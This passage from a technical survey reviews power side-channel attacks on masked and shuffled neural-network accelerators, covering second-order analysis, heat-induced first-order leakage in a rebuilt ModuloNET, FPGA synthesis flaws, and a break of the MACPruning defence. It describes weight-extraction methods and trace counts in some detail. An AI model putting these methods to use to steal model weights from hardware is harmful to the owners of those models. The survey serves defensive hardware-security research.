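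None of the four designs by Dubey's group is meant to hide the network's structure. MaskedNet assumes an attacker who knows the structure, and BoMaNet assumes one who knows the circuit down to individual logic gates. The papers on ModuloNET and the coprocessor assume that the structure is public or that the attacker has already found it by another method.

A competitor that learns a network's structure could train a substitute on its own data, as Hua's team did with its 24 candidate structures for AlexNet. Dubey and colleagues argue that the structure alone is not enough to copy a network, because a thief would still need training data and computing power, but this argument applies only to thieves who lack them.

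## Which leakage models are used against masked designs?

Researchers mostly attack masked designs with the same leakage models they use on unmasked ones, Hamming weight and Hamming distance. But they compare the models' predictions with a combination of two parts of the signal instead of the signal itself. In some newer attacks on ciphers, a neural network learns the leakage model from measurements.

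There is much less evidence about masked neural networks. The clearest example is still Dubey and colleagues' second-order attack on their own MaskedNet.

### Why a first-order prediction fails

BoMaNet's unmasked engine keeps a neuron's running sum in a 20-bit register. Dubey and colleagues describe how an attacker could target the fourth step of this sum. If p stands for the pixels and w for the weights, the predicted power is

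M = HD(w₀p₀ + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, w₀p₀ + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃)

where HD is the Hamming distance. The attacker knows the pixels and can calculate M for all 16 combinations of the four one-bit weights.

The masked engine stores each of these sums only as two shares, and each share on its own is a random 20-bit number. Such a number has ten ones on average, and if the masks are fresh at every step, successive shares differ in ten bits on average. Neither average depends on the weights, so the correct guess correlates with the power no better than the wrong ones, even with more traces.

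### Combining two parts of the signal

In *Power Analysis Part VII*, a lecture based on a 2000 paper by T. S. Messerges, Mooney (2025) presents second-order analysis as an extra preparation step. The attacker combines the data in a particular way before looking for differences between groups of traces.

If the chip handles the two shares at different times, the attacker has to search for the right pair of measurements to combine. A trace with 1,000 measurements has about 500,000 pairs, and one of BoMaNet's traces, with 15 million measurements, has more than 100 trillion. If the chip handles both shares at once, the attacker can skip this search and instead subtract the average from each measurement and square the result.

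The Hamming weight is useful again after this step. Suppose a chip splits an 8-bit secret into two Boolean shares, and its power draw is the total number of ones in both. Each bit position then behaves like a single masked bit, with an average of 1 and a variance of 1 if the secret bit is 0 and 0 if it is 1. Over all eight positions, this gives

average = 8

variance = 8 − Hamming weight of the secret

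The signal's average is the same for every secret, but its variance falls by one for each 1 bit in the secret. So the attacker can guess the secret, calculate its Hamming weight, and check whether that weight predicts the squared signal. The relationship is less simple for arithmetic shares because of carries between bits.

Dubey and colleagues did much the same with MaskedNet, comparing the squared signal with the Hamming-distance predictions from their first-order attack.

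Second-order attacks also work on masked ciphers. In Ledger Donjon's *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768*, masking stopped the first-order attack on Kyber768, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, but second-order correlation power analysis (CPA) still succeeded.

Some researchers also use the term "higher-order" for attacks on designs without masks. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from an unmasked network on an Nvidia GPU by combining the signals from several uses of the same weight with different inputs. This reduced the number of traces needed for one weight from an average of 100,000 to about 10,000. Each of those signals leaked the weight on its own, whereas the signals from a masked value reveal nothing until the attacker combines them. *Kraken* notes this difference, and its result is not evidence that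 masking fails.

### How noise and extra shares raise the number of traces

Combining measurements also amplifies their noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, in units of the power that a single bit adds. For an unmasked bit, the attacker compares two averages that differ by 1, and the number of traces needed grows with σ². With two shares, the attacker squares each measurement, noise included, and the number grows with σ⁴. With three shares, it grows with σ⁶. In general, for d shares and a lot of noise:

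number of traces ∝ σ²ᵈ

The table shows roughly how many traces each group needs for the leakage test to reach its threshold of 4.5. A secret bit is split into one, two or three Boolean shares, and the power draw is modelled as the number of ones plus random noise.

| Noise (σ) | Unmasked | Two shares | Three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 162 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 53,000 | 4.6 million |
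| 10 | 4,100 | 820,000 | 276 million |
| 20 | 16,000 | 13 million | 17 billion |

A second share only quadruples the attacker's work when there is little noise, but multiplies it by about 200 when σ = 10. At that noise level, a third share multiplies the work by more than 300 again. Recording the two groups of 276 million traces each would take more than five years at BoMaNet's rate of two million traces a week.

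Real circuits are more complicated, but measurements on masked networks show the same pattern. The second-order attack on MaskedNet needed about 18 times as many traces as the first-order attack did with the random-number generator off. This modest increase is consistent with the test board's low noise.

Dubey and colleagues tested 32 copies of BoMaNet's masked AND gate at once because a single gate's signal was too faint to detect above the noise, even with ten million traces.

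They also point out that a network's weights usually stay the same, so an attacker can keep collecting traces. Many systems replace their cipher keys regularly, which limits how many traces an attacker can collect for one key.

A third share would help against such a patient attacker, but the accelerators that Dubey's group built have only two. The researchers think versions with more shares are possible but warn that they need careful design. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware*, they tried shuffling, which adds less overhead.

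### A masked network that shuffles its neurons

The 2021 paper first replaces BoMaNet's 100-cycle masked adder with a masked Kogge–Stone adder, which works out the carries in parallel and takes about 30 cycles. The new adder determines whether each bit position creates a carry or would pass one on from below. It then merges neighbouring positions into larger and larger groups until it has computed every carry.

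With the faster adder, the accelerator needs to store only 32 running sums at a time instead of 101. The next table shows the effect on the number of lookup tables:

| Part of the accelerator | Original adder | Kogge–Stone adder, with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Adder | 929 | 1,572 |
| Random-number generators | 1,188 | 3,112 |
| Storage and rotation of running sums | 5,486 | 1,792 |
| Whole accelerator | 9,818 | 8,740 |

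The faster adder needs more masked AND gates and so more random bits, which cancels much of the saving. Dubey and colleagues report that the area-delay overhead falls from 5.4 to 4.7 times the unmasked design. These figures count only lookup tables, which they consider the scarce resource on their FPGA. If area also includes flip-flops, as in their comparison with MaskedNet, the overhead falls from about 6.1 to 5.7.

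Shuffling then changes when each neuron is computed. The neurons in a layer don't depend on each other, so the accelerator can start at a random one, continue to the end of the layer, and return to the beginning for the rest. This adds only 16 lookup tables and 10 flip-flops. A completely random order would be harder to predict, but the circuit to generate it is much larger and could take a variable amount of time, which might leak information.

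When the order of the neurons is shuffled, an attacker who looks at a fixed moment in the trace sees the targeted neuron in only one trace out of p. The correlation falls by a factor of p, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of p². For a layer of 1,024 neurons, p² is about a million. Shuffling a block cipher typically gives a factor of about a hundred, because a cipher has fewer independent operations to rearrange.

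The million-fold increase is a calculation that the measurements don't confirm. According to the paper's introduction, shuffling raises second-order security to at least three million traces, and according to the abstract, it impedes "a straightforward second-order attack". But the only second-order tests in the results section are the earlier ones on BoMaNet and the 32 AND gates, and none covers the shuffled design. Those tests check for leakage and don't try to recover weights, so the paper doesn't show how many traces a second-order attack would need with or without shuffling.

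An attacker might also get around shuffling by converting each trace to its frequency spectrum, which depends less on when an operation happens. Dubey and colleagues ran a first-order leakage test on these spectra with two million traces and found no significant leakage.

They also tried a smaller masked AND gate that fits in a single lookup table. It cut the number of lookup tables in the design by a factor of 2.7 and flip-flops by a factor of 3, but glitches inside the tables caused first-order leakage that was detectable after about 270,000 traces. The researchers suggest that this leakage might still be acceptable for some networks, because an attacker could extract them with a few million ordinary queries.

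That argument has two weaknesses. The leak appears well before a few million traces, although detecting a leak takes fewer traces than recovering weights from it. An attacker who uses power analysis also doesn't need to see the network's outputs, so a product that hides them could still be vulnerable.

### Learning the leakage model

Sanjaya and colleagues describe several refinements of the models that just count bits. The switching-distance model gives a change from 0 to 1 a different cost from a change from 1 to 0. The stochastic model gives each bit its own coefficient:

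predicted power = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈

Here x₁ to x₈ are the bits of a value, and the coefficients b₀ to b₈ come from measurements with known data. If b₁ to b₈ are all equal, the model is the Hamming weight with a different scale and offset.

A leakage model that adds up a separate contribution from each bit can't describe interactions between bits. For example, two neighbouring wires might together draw less power than the sum of what each draws alone. A neural network can learn such effects. *SCAUL* (2020) cites an earlier network that predicts the average power from the bits of the data, and another approach that sorts traces of known data into clusters with similar power consumption and uses the clusters as the leakage model.

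In *Neural Leakage Model*, Yap, Bhasin and Zhang (2025) train a neural network to replace the Hamming weight in correlation power analysis (CPA) and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

Neural networks are usually hard to interpret, but Yap and colleagues can rewrite theirs as an equivalent polynomial. This is possible because any function of a few bits can be written as a sum of the bits and their products. For two bits, the result might look like this:

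predicted power = x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.3x₁x₂

An engineer could tell from this that the second bit draws more power than the first, and that the two together draw slightly less than expected. The polynomial could therefore help designers find the cause of a leak as well as help attackers exploit it.

Yap and colleagues tested the model on four datasets from small microcontrollers, multi-core Arm systems and FPGAs. The CHES2025 dataset is so noisy that, to their knowledge, no earlier CPA attack had recovered its key. In higher-order CPA against masked implementations, the model matched or outperformed the alternatives.

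A better leakage model makes the attacker's predictions more accurate, so fewer traces may be enough. It doesn't undo masking, because the attacker still has to combine parts of the signal and overcome the amplified noise. All the targets were ciphers, and there seems to be no published test on a masked neural network, so it is unknown how much a better model would help against one.

### Attackers with a practice device

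The Neural Leakage Model needs profiling data, traces recorded while the attacker knows what the device is computing. *Power side-channel leakage localization through adversarial training of deep neural networks* (Gammell, Raghunathan and Roy, 2024) defines a profiled attacker as one who has a clone of the target and can choose its inputs and secret key. An unprofiled attacker has only the victim's traces and usually must assume a leakage model, as in ordinary CPA.

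Fillo and colleagues used a template attack, which is a type of profiled attack, on an unmasked microcontroller. For each Hamming weight, their template records the average signal at several moments and how the signals at those moments vary together. They gave all the other weights new random values every 100 traces to keep the templates from depending on one particular network.

Masking makes profiling harder because the attacker may not know the random masks, even on the practice device. Gammell and colleagues note that many studies assume the attacker does know them, although a real product would probably keep them hidden. If the attacker doesn't know the masks, methods that examine each moment separately miss the leak.

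Deep learning can find a combination of moments without the attacker specifying where to look. In *Make Some Noise*, Kim, Picek and colleagues apply convolutional neural networks to profiled attacks on ciphers. They report that the few results so far suggest such networks can break even protected implementations.

Gammell and colleagues use the same ability for defence. They train one network to recover a secret from traces and a second to prevent this by adding as little noise as possible. The second network learns to put most of its noise where the trace leaks, which shows the designer what to fix. On artificial data, the method located leaks in masked values without knowledge of the masks. Its results on real traces were weak because it is very sensitive to its settings.

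Their paper also gives a reason to interpret failed attacks cautiously. Neural networks often fail to learn complicated relationships in their data when simpler ones are available, and they are known to miss the XOR of two shares. A trained network may therefore fail to recover a secret even when the design leaks it.

Profiled attacks on masked neural networks remain largely unexplored. Wei et al., Meyers et al. and Fillo et al. all profiled unmasked designs. Dubey et al. left profiled attacks on MaskedNet as an open problem, so their failed first-order attack doesn't show how well MaskedNet would resist an attacker with a practice device.

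## Why can a correctly masked FPGA design still leak?

Masking proofs assume that the shares of a secret leak independently. If a chip stores a secret x as two shares, x₁ and x₂, its power draw should be the sum of two separate effects:

P = L₁(x₁) + L₂(x₂)

Masking with two shares splits a secret value x into two parts and assumes that each part contributes separately to the chip's power consumption. Each share on its own is random, so the average of the summed contributions is the same whatever x is. On a real chip, the assumption can fail even if the designer makes no mistake, because the circuits for both shares draw current from the same supply. FPGA design software can also combine the shares when it optimizes a circuit.

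Slight interference between the shares is enough to cause a leak. In the earlier example, a secret bit is split into two Boolean shares, and the power draw is the number of ones in them. If each share slightly weakens the other's signal when both are 1, the chip might draw 1.9 units instead of 2. The average draw is then 0.95 for a secret of 0 and still 1 for a secret of 1, so a first-order attack can tell them apart.

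As noise increases, a first-order leak like this becomes harder to detect, but more slowly than a second-order one. At a noise level of σ = 10, the leakage test would need about 1.6 million traces per group to detect the first-order leak and 820,000 to detect the second-order one. At σ = 20, it would need 6.5 million for the first-order leak and 13 million for the second-order one. Even weak interference can therefore cancel much of the benefit of masking on a noisy chip.

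### Shares that use the same power supply

The voltage dips that on-chip sensors measure also affect a masked circuit. When the circuit for one share switches, the gates that process the other share slow down slightly, which changes their glitches and the power they draw. The voltage regulator reacts too slowly to prevent this.

In *Hardware Masking, Revisited*, De Cnudde, Ender and Moradi (2018) tested whether the effect is large enough to break first-order masking. They put four copies of a circuit on a Spartan-6 FPGA and gave each active copy one share of a secret. The circuit repeated a step of AES that consists only of XOR gates, so each copy could process its share separately. The copies had no logic or wiring in common, which ruled out a flaw in the masking scheme as the cause of any leakage.

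They still detected first-order leakage in tests with 100 million traces. They then varied the conditions:

| Change | Effect on first-order leakage |
|---|---|
| Higher supply voltage | Stronger |
| Smaller measuring resistor in the supply line | Stronger, because the chip receives a higher voltage |
| Higher temperature | Stronger |
| Faster clock or larger circuit | Stronger |
| Three or four shares instead of two | Weaker |
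| Greater distance between the shares | Little change |
| Wires for both shares routed through the same switches | Little change |

The small effect of distance is surprising because *Does coupling affect the security of masked implementations?*, a 2017 study that De Cnudde also worked on, argued that shares placed close together interfere more strongly through the power lines. It found that the same circuit could start to leak when its components were placed elsewhere on the chip. Placement also changes the length of the wires and the timing of signals, which may explain the difference.

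De Cnudde and colleagues also tested published cipher designs, because they had designed their own circuit to make leakage easy to see and nothing else was active on the chip. A three-share version of PRESENT, a small cipher, showed no first-order leakage with 200 million traces under common laboratory settings, but leaked at a higher supply voltage. Two masked AES designs, including the domain-oriented design by Gross and colleagues, leaked within 100 million traces at room temperature and the board's factory settings. Both leaked with three shares as well as with two.

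These tests detected leakage but did not recover any keys. With two shares, a second-order attack would also be easier than exploiting the first-order leakage, since second-order leakage from the XOR circuit was visible after a couple of thousand traces. First-order leakage matters more for designs with three shares, which are supposed to force attackers into a much noisier third-order attack.

Someone with access to the board may be able to make the interference worse. *An In-Depth Evaluation of Externally Amplified Coupling (EAC) Attacks*, by Gur, Gross and colleagues, describes an earlier demonstration on a two-share design, in which changes to the power-measurement setup caused significant coupling from outside the chip.

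Registers may be another weak point. Domain-oriented masking relies on them to stop glitches, but Reefat, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues found in *Glitch Propagation through Flip-Flops Endangers Masking Schemes* (2026) that registers don't stop glitches completely. In a transistor-level simulation, a glitch at a flip-flop's input caused a disturbance about 1/2,400 as large at its output. That disturbance was enough to produce first-order leakage from a masked AND gate, even though every component had its own power supply.

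It is less clear that this would matter in practice, because the simulation had no noise. Averaging n traces reduces random noise only by a factor of √n, so to make up for the weak signal an attacker would need closer to 2,400² (about 5.8 million) times as many traces, rather than the 2,400 traces that Reefat and colleagues suggest averaging. They also simulated a custom chip, and expect coupling through the power supply to be the bigger problem on FPGAs.

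### A flaw in the rebuilt ModuloNET

Mehta and colleagues looked for this kind of leakage in ModuloNET, a masked neural network that uses arithmetic shares for its sums and Boolean shares for its activation function. Its code was not public, so they rebuilt it on an Artix-7 FPGA from the published description. To record traces faster, they reduced the network to 100 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and ten outputs.

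The first version of the masked design leaked in a test with only 100,000 traces. Checking its modules with VERICA showed that the leak came from the module that converts Boolean shares to arithmetic ones.

The activation function produces one bit per neuron, split into two one-bit shares, which the chip stores in memory until the next layer needs them. The next layer works with 15-bit numbers, so the circuit extends each share with 14 random bits before converting it. The published design did this after reading the shares from memory.

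The module passed the ordinary probing check but failed the one that accounts for glitches, because a probe at one point inside the module could pick up information about the Boolean shares. The researchers fixed this by adding the random bits before the shares go into memory, so that the conversion starts from complete 15-bit numbers that have already settled.

The original ModuloNET may never have had this flaw. Its designers reported no leakage in their tests, and Mehta and colleagues think the designers may have avoided the problem in their code. But a careful reader who built the circuit from the paper would have ended up with the flaw, as Mehta's team did.

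The repaired design showed no first-order leakage with two million traces. A first-order attack on it failed with 500,000 traces, while a second-order attack succeeded with about 200,000. The second-order result shows that the first-order attack targeted the right part of the computation and had a reasonable number of traces.

### What happened when the chip got hot

Heat changes how fast gates switch. In Mehta's measurements, a signal took 85 picoseconds to pass through a chain of ten lookup tables at 25 °C, 77 at 61.5 °C, and 109 at a still higher temperature. Such changes alter the glitches and how the shares' circuits affect each other, so shares that leak independently at room temperature may stop doing so when the chip is hot.

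In the main experiment, activity in the chip's own memory blocks raised its temperature from about 42 to 73 °C. The leakage test with two million traces then detected first-order leakage, and first-order attacks began to work. The researchers also heated the board in a climate chamber, without the extra memory activity. The table shows how many traces each attack needed:

| Design and chip temperature | Attack | Hidden layer | Output layer |
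|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers off, normal temperature | First-order | 230,000 | 70,000 |
| Masked, normal temperature | First-order | Failed with 500,000 | Failed with 500,000 |
| Masked, normal temperature | Second-order | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Masked, about 73 °C from internal activity | First-order | 880,000 | 200,000 |
| Masked, about 70 °C in a climate chamber | First-order | 70,000 | 110,000 |

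A first-order attack on the hidden layer also failed with a million traces at normal temperature, so collecting more data alone does not explain the success with 880,000. In the attacks on the internally heated chip, only the correct guess out of 15 crossed the threshold for a significant correlation.

With internal heating, the output layer leaked more clearly than the hidden layer, while in the chamber the attacks on both layers were about equally effective. Mehta and colleagues suggest this may be because the chamber heats the chip more evenly, but they leave the question to future research. Internal activity heated the chip to 73 °C, which was within its permitted range, so its temperature protection would not have stopped the attack.

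Internal heating did not make a first-order attack better than the second-order attack already available. On the hidden layer, the second-order attack on the cooler chip needed less than a quarter as many traces as the first-order attack on the internally heated one. On the output layer, the two needed about the same number. A first-order attack needed clearly fewer traces than a second-order one only in the climate chamber. The result is still important because ModuloNET claims first-order security, and the design lost that security when the chip was heated.

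In the climate chamber, the attack on the masked hidden layer needed 70,000 traces, fewer than the 230,000 needed at normal temperature with masking effectively switched off. Even if the heat completely undid the masking, that wouldn't explain the lower count, so something else must have changed too. The heat may have strengthened the signal in other ways, or the number of traces needed may vary a lot between experiments. These counts are therefore only rough measures of how much protection the heat removed.

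The experiment also differed from an attack on a real ModuloNET accelerator in several ways:

- **The circuit.** The rebuilt version used 15,807 lookup tables, compared with 5,635 in the original. A larger circuit draws more power, which made leakage stronger in De Cnudde's tests.
- **The memory.** The leakage test needed the network's input memory to stay unchanged, so the researchers added 120 memory blocks to produce the heat. The complete design used 97 percent of the memory blocks on the chip.
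- **The size.** Mehta and colleagues argue that a network with 784 inputs would get even hotter. But when they estimated the temperature of such a design on a larger FPGA, the result was 64 °C, cooler than their small version.
- **The temperature readings.** The board they attacked had no suitable sensor, so they measured the temperature on a different board with a similar chip. A software estimate for normal operation came within two degrees of that measurement.
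- **The weights.** The attacks tested a few guesses about a small part of the network. Extracting all the weights would take much more computation, and the researchers did not try it.

The researchers also made all the measurements with equipment attached to the board. They discussed using on-chip sensors to attack a heated accelerator remotely but did not demonstrate such an attack. One difficulty is that temperature changes can disturb the sensors too.

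These limits make it uncertain how easily someone could attack a finished product this way. They do not affect the main comparison, in which the same circuit passed a first-order test at normal temperature and failed it when hot.

### When design software merges the shares

A designer usually describes an FPGA circuit in a hardware language. Design software turns the description into lookup tables and registers, a step called synthesis, and then places and connects them. The software optimizes the circuit for size and speed, and it normally has no information about which signals are shares that have to stay apart.

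In *Security Aspects of Masking on FPGAs*, Gigerl, Pretterhofer and Mangard found two common optimizations that can break a masked circuit. They started with a domain-oriented AND gate, which calculates the mixed products x₁y₂ ⊕ r and x₂y₁ ⊕ r separately. Xilinx's Vivado software merged both calculations into one physical lookup table with two outputs to save space.

The merged table gives the right answers, but all four shares now enter it. If they arrive at different times, the table's outputs can briefly depend on a combination of them. With six million traces, the researchers detected first-order leakage from the merged version and none from the version with separate tables. Vivado merged the tables only when it placed the circuit on the chip, so a designer who inspected the synthesized design would not have seen the problem.

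The other optimization, register retiming, moves registers to shorten the slowest path in a circuit. Gigerl and colleagues tested it on a masked AND gate with three shares, using an older Xilinx program, ISE, which applies retiming by default. The program moved two registers past a lookup table and then merged several tables. This cut the number of lookup tables in that part of the circuit from four to two, but it removed the register that ensured a random bit was added in time. A test with 30 million traces showed first-order leakage with retiming and none without it.

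Both AND gates had passed a formal security check as circuits for a custom chip. The check could not detect the problem because it came before the FPGA software rearranged the gates.

Designers of masked neural networks already try to prevent these changes. Dubey and colleagues switched off lookup-table merging and register reordering when they built BoMaNet, and Mehta's team used similar settings. Gigerl and colleagues point out that switching off optimizations everywhere also makes the parts that handle no secrets less efficient. But finding every risky merge in a large circuit by hand is hard.

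### What formal verification can and can't catch

Formal verification uses mathematics instead of measurements to check whether a circuit meets a security definition. Unlike a pass in a leakage test, a pass in formal verification doesn't depend on the number of traces. Formal verification can also identify the wire that causes a leak, as it did for Mehta's team.

Gigerl and colleagues built FENIX, which they describe as the first formal tool for checking masked circuits as they will run on an FPGA. It reads the final list of lookup tables, registers and connections after the design software has optimized the circuit. To account for glitches, it treats each lookup table as if it might briefly output any function of its inputs. This worst-case approach avoids missing leaks caused by glitches, but it can also flag safe circuits.

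FENIX checked most first-order AND gates in less than a second. Checking a full round of the cipher Ascon, which has more than 5,000 nodes, took nine minutes when glitches were ignored and 9.5 hours when they were included. For a masked AES S-box of only 409 nodes, the check took under five minutes without glitches but had not finished after a week with them.

A complete neural-network accelerator is much larger, which makes speed an obstacle. FENIX also can't check circuits with control signals and state machines, the logic that steps a circuit through its operations. An accelerator like ModuloNET needs this logic to reuse the same hardware for one neuron after another. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) introduces MaskedHLSVerif, a tool for checking hardware that design software generates from masked programs, but it too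 is meant for cryptographic algorithms.

Mehta and colleagues verified ModuloNET one module at a time. They gave VERICA a version of each module built from ordinary logic gates, not the lookup tables that Vivado later put on the FPGA. This check found the conversion flaw, but it could not have revealed lookup tables that Vivado merged. To guard against merging, they relied on software settings and on leakage tests of the finished circuit.

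Even a perfect check of the final circuit would not have predicted the effect of heat, because VERICA's probing models do not include interference through the power supply. In *Coupling Leakage in Theory and Practice*, Müller, Lammers and colleagues (2026) explain that gate-level tools can't detect coupling because it arises at a lower, physical level. They extended an existing evaluation tool, PROLEAD, to look for leaks caused by the placement and wiring of masked FPGA designs, and confirmed in experiments that flaws in placement and wiring can cause measurable leakage. They studied cryptographic circuits, so it is not yet known how well the approach would work on an accelerator.

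Probing proofs also provide little information about noise, which masking needs to be effective. Hesse, Feldtkeller and colleagues (2025) found that a masked circuit may need more noise if some values of a share are more likely than others. This could matter for neural networks that avoid wrap-around arithmetic. MaskedNet, for example, splits a pixel into a random number and a difference whose sign depends partly on the pixel.

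### Proposed remedies

De Cnudde and colleagues suggest three ways to keep the shares independent, one of which is to process them at different times, so that no clock cycle involves all the shares of a secret. The circuit would lose much of the speed that makes FPGAs attractive, and it might still leak at high clock frequencies if the effects of one cycle last into the next. Reefat and colleagues also favour processing the shares at different times, because this would prevent glitches from combining them.

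A second option is to put voltage regulators inside the chip, as many commercial smart cards do. De Cnudde and colleagues leave open whether the leakage would still appear in electromagnetic measurements. The third is to give each share its own supply line. That may work for sums, where the shares stay apart, but it is unclear how to power a masked AND gate, which has to combine shares of different secrets. An FPGA customer could not add either feature to an existing chip. De Cnudde's team did not test any of the three options.

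Mehta and colleagues suggest limiting heat by arranging a network's data in memory to reduce power use. They cite a method that does this for image processing on FPGAs, but nobody knows whether it would reduce leakage from a masked design. A designer could also store the inputs outside the chip and load them on a controlled schedule. This would remove the internal source of heat, but limited memory bandwidth would slow the accelerator, and anyone with a probe on the memory bus could see the extra traffic. It would also not protect against an attacker who heats the whole board. Mehta and colleagues tested neither remedy.

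## What do defences other than masking add against power analysis?

Masked accelerators needed several times the resources of unmasked ones, and some were still vulnerable to second-order attacks or to heat. Several research groups have tried defences that use fewer resources, known as hiding, which keep the secret values whole and make their signal harder to find.

A designer can hide a signal by balancing it or by scrambling it. A perfectly balanced circuit would draw the same power for every value, so its power trace would reveal nothing about them. Real circuits are not perfectly balanced, as Dubey and colleagues found when they tried to balance the sign bit in MaskedNet. Casalino and colleagues list newer attempts at hiding, including a systolic array built from balanced logic and a circuit that keeps switching its clock frequency and phase. Scrambling leaves the information in the trace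 but moves it around, so the attacker needs more traces or a way to realign them.

### Shuffling, and the routine that gave it away

A neuron can add up its products in any order and get the same sum, so a device can use a new random order for every inference. Spreading an operation evenly over p moments multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by about p², as with the shuffled neurons of Dubey and colleagues. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 47 million measurements for a network with layers of only 15, 10 and 10 neurons.

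But each multiplication still leaks as much as before, so an attacker who learns the order can put each trace back in sequence and undo the protection.

Software usually generates the shuffled order with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which works backwards through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen item at or before its position. To choose among m positions, it divides a large random number by m and keeps the remainder. *BlackJack* (2023) presents the first side-channel attack on this kind of shuffling. The power draw of the division reveals the numbers used, which in turn reveal every swap. The paper also proposes moving the shuffling into a dedicated unit inside the processor, which added 2.46 percent to the area of a small Arm-based chip, 3.28 percent to its power and 0.56 percent to its latency.

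An existing microcontroller can't gain a new hardware unit, so Puškáč's team changed the software. Their routine disguises the random number before the division and removes the disguise afterwards. Suppose the routine has to choose among 7 positions and the random number is 10. Dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, which is the position. To disguise the 10, the routine multiplies it by a secret number, here 3, and adds a random multiple of 7, here 28. The result is 58, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The routine then multiplies this 2 by 5, which cancels the secret 3 because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. This gives 10, whose remainder is the correct 3. The last step uses only doubling, adding and subtracting, so an attacker who can read the division sees 58, 7 and 2 but not the position.

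The researchers tested the routine on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller running a tiny network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. CPA recovered a weight from a few hundred traces without shuffling, but failed with 50,000 traces with shuffling. Under the p² rule, shuffling seven positions should multiply the number of traces needed by 49, to perhaps 10,000 or 25,000, so the shuffle did at least as well as the rule predicts. However, the attack searched all seven positions for the weight and did not try to read the order, so only the argument about the division supports the repair itself.

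The attack did recover the weight's sign, which the researchers attribute to most of their test values being positive. Individual neurons also remained visible in the trace, so shuffling did not hide the network's structure.

The repaired routine takes 2.5 to 3.4 times as long as ordinary Fisher–Yates. Because the multiplications take far longer than the shuffling, this adds only 4 percent to the time of a shuffled inference with 100 neurons per layer, and 0.49 percent with 1,000. Inference with the repaired routine takes 4 to 10 percent longer than unprotected inference.

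*ShuffleV* (2025) describes a processor on a PYNQ-Z2 FPGA board that also shuffles individual instructions. When it ran a neural network, the multiply-and-accumulate operations ran anywhere from about 13 clock cycles early to 19 cycles late. An even spread over those 33 positions would multiply the number of traces an attack needs by about 1,100, and an uneven spread would multiply it by less. In nearly 29 percent of cycles, only one instruction was ready to run, so the processor could not shuffle.

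This problem is worse on a parallel accelerator. Brosch and colleagues point out that if all the neurons in a layer run at once, there is no order to randomize. They recommend shuffling for accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at a time.

### Skipping operations at random

*MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that skips the multiplications for a random selection of pixels in each inference. The network can often still recognize the picture without those pixels. The defence covers only the first layer, because an attacker needs that layer's outputs to attack the next one.

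Skipping causes the attacker two difficulties. Later multiplications happen earlier than expected, and the running sum depends on which pixels the device has skipped so far. Before the tenth pixel, for example, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. If the device processes each pixel with probability p, Ding and colleagues calculate that the number of traces needed for the j-th weight rises by a factor of

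R = 1 / (p² × max(p, 1 − p)²⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

For p = 0.5 this comes to 4ʲ, which is 4 for the first weight and 1,024 for the fifth. An attack that needs 1,000 traces without the defence would need more than a million from the fifth weight onwards. Electromagnetic measurements on a Cortex-M4 agreed well with the formula.

Skipping pixels also makes the network less accurate. When the device skipped 30 percent of pixels at random, the accuracy of the image classifier MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.48 percent of its original value. To limit this, Ding and colleagues trained a map of the most important 40 percent of pixels. The device always processed these and skipped each of the others half the time, which reduced the drop to 1.72 percent. Inference took only 0.61 percent longer. For comparison, they cite 18 percent more latency for an earlier shuffling defence and 127 percent more clock cycles for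 a masked network.

In January 2026, Casalino and colleagues showed that the map made the defence vulnerable, because processing an important pixel, processing an unimportant one and skipping one each left a recognizable pattern in the power trace. An attacker could therefore tell from a single trace which pixels the device had skipped. This removes both difficulties, because the attacker then knows which pixels went into the sum and when each multiplication happened.

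They wrote their own version of MACPruning, since the original code was not public, and ran it on a Cortex-M4. The network's first layer had five neurons with 32 inputs each, and the attacks targeted seven weights per neuron with up to 50,000 traces:

| Defence | Attack | Important weights recovered | Other weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Ordinary CPA | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| On | Ordinary CPA | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
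| On | CPA that takes the skipping into account | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

The attack recovered the less important weights by accident. On this processor, a weight also leaked while the device handled the next one, and in this test an important weight followed each less important one.

The researchers made the attack somewhat easier by assuming that the attacker already knew all the earlier weights when attacking each one, and by leaving out the first weight of each neuron. The 96 percent is therefore the success rate for individual weights, not for copying a whole layer. The comparison between the three rows is still fair because the same assumptions applied to all of them.

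A programmer could rewrite the code so that important and unimportant pixels look alike when the device processes them. Casalino and colleagues argue, without testing it, that this would not be enough, because skipping a multiplication would still look different from performing it. To preserve accuracy, the device never skips the important pixels, so the attacker would still get a steady signal from the most valuable weights.

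Both teams used microcontrollers. An FPGA accelerator might not produce the same patterns, but if it skips work to save time, its running time could reveal what it skipped.

### Why the attacker has to know about the defence

The second and third rows of the table come from the same traces. Changing only the analysis raised the share of important weights recovered from 12 to 96 percent. The failure of an attack designed for an unprotected device is little evidence that a defence works, because almost any change to the timing will disrupt an attack that relies on each operation happening at a fixed moment.

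Real attackers can adapt by reading the paper that describes the defence, buying a protected device and studying it. Designers should therefore assume the attacker knows everything except the random numbers, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

Ding and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about MACPruning, and worked out a theoretical limit on how much such an attacker could gain by combining the signals from different skipping patterns at the same moment. They did not consider an attacker who reads the pattern directly from the trace. Testing against an adaptive attacker covers only the attacks the tester thinks of, so it helps if somebody other than the designer does the testing.

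### Running several channels at once

A designer can also hide a multiplication by running others at the same time. In *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization* (2025), Zhu, Lin and Zhou rearranged the arithmetic of a convolution layer so that the circuit takes one input value at a time and multiplies it by weights from several kernels at once, one for each output channel. They built the first layers of three networks on a PYNQ-Z2, in a setup that imitates an FPGA with several users.

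| Design | Channels at once | Attack success | Average rank of the correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
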